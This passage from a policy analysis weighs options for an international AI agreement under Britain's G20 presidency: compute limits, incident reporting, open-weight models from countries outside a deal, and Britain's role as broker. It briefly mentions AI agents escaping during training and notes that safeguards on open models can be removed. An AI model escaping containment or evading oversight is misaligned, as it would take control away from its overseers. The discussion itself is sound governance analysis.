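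The IAEA's job is easier in one respect because it looks for physical material. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and designs its checks around that amount. No equivalent amount of computing identifies a dangerous model, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below a limit of 10^26 operations. A treaty would therefore need both a compute limit, so that inspectors know where to look, and a capability test for deciding which models may be released.

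Politics is the larger obstacle. In the United States, a president would have to be willing to submit the treaty, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to support it. China would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that may also serve its armed forces, while the United States restricts China's chip purchases. Research on inspection is still worth doing before either government is ready, because even after a crisis, governments will find it hard to sign a treaty if nobody can check compliance.

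Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, but needs the United States and China to join. Binding limits plainly do need both countries, but incident reporting depends on them less. The EU already requires incident reports from American developers that sell there, so it and its partners could agree on a common form and share what they are allowed to before either country joins. They would still miss incidents in foreign laboratories that developers did not have to report in Europe.

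### Open-weight models from outside the agreement

If Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada and even the United States agreed to hold back any model that could seriously help with cyberattacks, a Chinese company outside the agreement could still publish one. AISI found that two leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so the members might have roughly that long before a comparable open model appeared.

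They would have longer if they kept moving and less time than they might hope if they slowed down a lot. If members cut their pace of progress to a fraction r of its usual speed while outsiders carry on as before, a lead of L months lasts for:

L / (1 − r)

If members slow to half speed, outsiders close a lead of four to seven months in eight to 14 months. If members slow to three-quarters speed, this takes 16 to 28 months, and if they stop completely, it takes four to seven months.

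The formula probably overstates how independent outsiders are. Their developers learn from research published in member countries and can train on the answers of closed models, so they might slow down too. They also need chips, which members partly control. AISI's estimate covers only two models and one kind of danger, so the gap could be different for biological risks. The estimate also doesn't measure how far ahead the closed companies' unreleased models are.

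Whether an agreement can work despite the gap depends on the danger. If members want to prevent agents from escaping during training at OpenAI or Anthropic, better containment at those companies works regardless of what anyone else publishes. If they want to keep a capability away from criminals, the agreement can only delay access. AISI might see a closed model six weeks before launch, which would give defenders about five and a half to eight and a half months before an equivalent open model appeared. Software companies can fix many weaknesses in that time, particularly with the new model's help, but most countries could not build better defences against a new disease so quickly.

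Members could also ban websites and cloud companies in their territory from hosting a dangerous open model. This would keep it away from careless users and most businesses, but a determined attacker could download it from elsewhere and run it privately.

Harmonised rules can fully cover open models only if the countries that produce them take part. A narrow agreement with China might require developers to run an agreed set of biological and cyber tests before publishing a model's parameters. Developers would run these tests with refusals switched off, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. Compliance would be much easier to check than compliance with a limit on training, because AISI or anyone else could download the published model and repeat the tests without visiting a Chinese data centre. However, a violation would be discovered only after publication, when it was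 too late to recall the files.

China might have its own reasons to accept this. A model that can attack British hospitals can also attack Chinese ones, and the Chinese government already controls what public chatbots may say. But it has presented open models as a benefit to poorer countries, and would probably ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips. It would also expect Western countries to follow the same rule. That could affect France, whose president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed in September that countries pool money and computing power to build a frontier open-source model that doesn't depend on the United States or China.

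### Whether Britain can be an honest broker

Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker". On the eve of the UN meeting, he called the country "uniquely positioned", citing its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of AISI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In the speech itself, he also described Britain as America's closest ally, which may make China's government less willing to accept Britain as a neutral broker.

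Some evidence supports the claim. Britain got the United States and China to sign the same declaration at Bletchley, despite objections at home. Former prime minister Liz Truss argued that nobody could expect China to keep to anything it signed there. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) saw AI safety as one of the few openings for cooperation between London and Beijing. AISI has also published an embarrassing account of an American company's model.

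But even at Bletchley, Chinese officials were not admitted to every session on safety. Britain is now building a partnership with the US Department of War on military AI, and it promises to share sensitive findings with Canada through Five Eyes intelligence channels. A Chinese developer would have good reason to fear that anything it gave AISI would reach the US government. AISI can test Chinese models that are already public, but it cannot realistically ask for unreleased ones on the terms American companies give it.

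A broker doesn't have to be neutral. The United States was Israel's ally when it brokered the 1978 Camp David agreements with Egypt, and the alliance helped because Washington could win concessions from Israel. This approach requires influence over the ally, and Britain has much less over Washington than Washington had over Israel. Recovering AISI's access to American models took weeks of lobbying, and Burnham went into his first meeting with Trump aiming to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

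The United States and China may not need a go-between. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and are setting up their own channel. If the two countries want a neutral place or a third party for technical talks, Singapore is a stronger candidate than Britain. It belongs to the Network, signed the Norwegian–Finnish call, and has good relations with both countries. Switzerland, which is due to host the next AI summit in 2027, could also serve.

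Britain is better placed to mediate between the United States and the countries that signed the Norwegian–Finnish call. It has close ties to both sides and shares some views with each. It wants more testing and transparency than Trump does, and is warier of new institutions and compulsory rules than Norway is. Both sides could plausibly accept a text on incident reporting that used existing bodies. AISI can also offer its definitions and test methods to China as openly as to anyone else, and apply the same tests to Chinese and American open models. That would make it an honest source of evidence, even if few people in Beijing see the British government as impartial.

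Other countries will have a reason to take the claim seriously if the draft that Britain circulates before the Manchester summit includes something Washington initially opposed, such as sharing incident reports with governments outside American alliances. They will probably treat Britain as a technically capable American ally if the draft includes only what the White House had already accepted.
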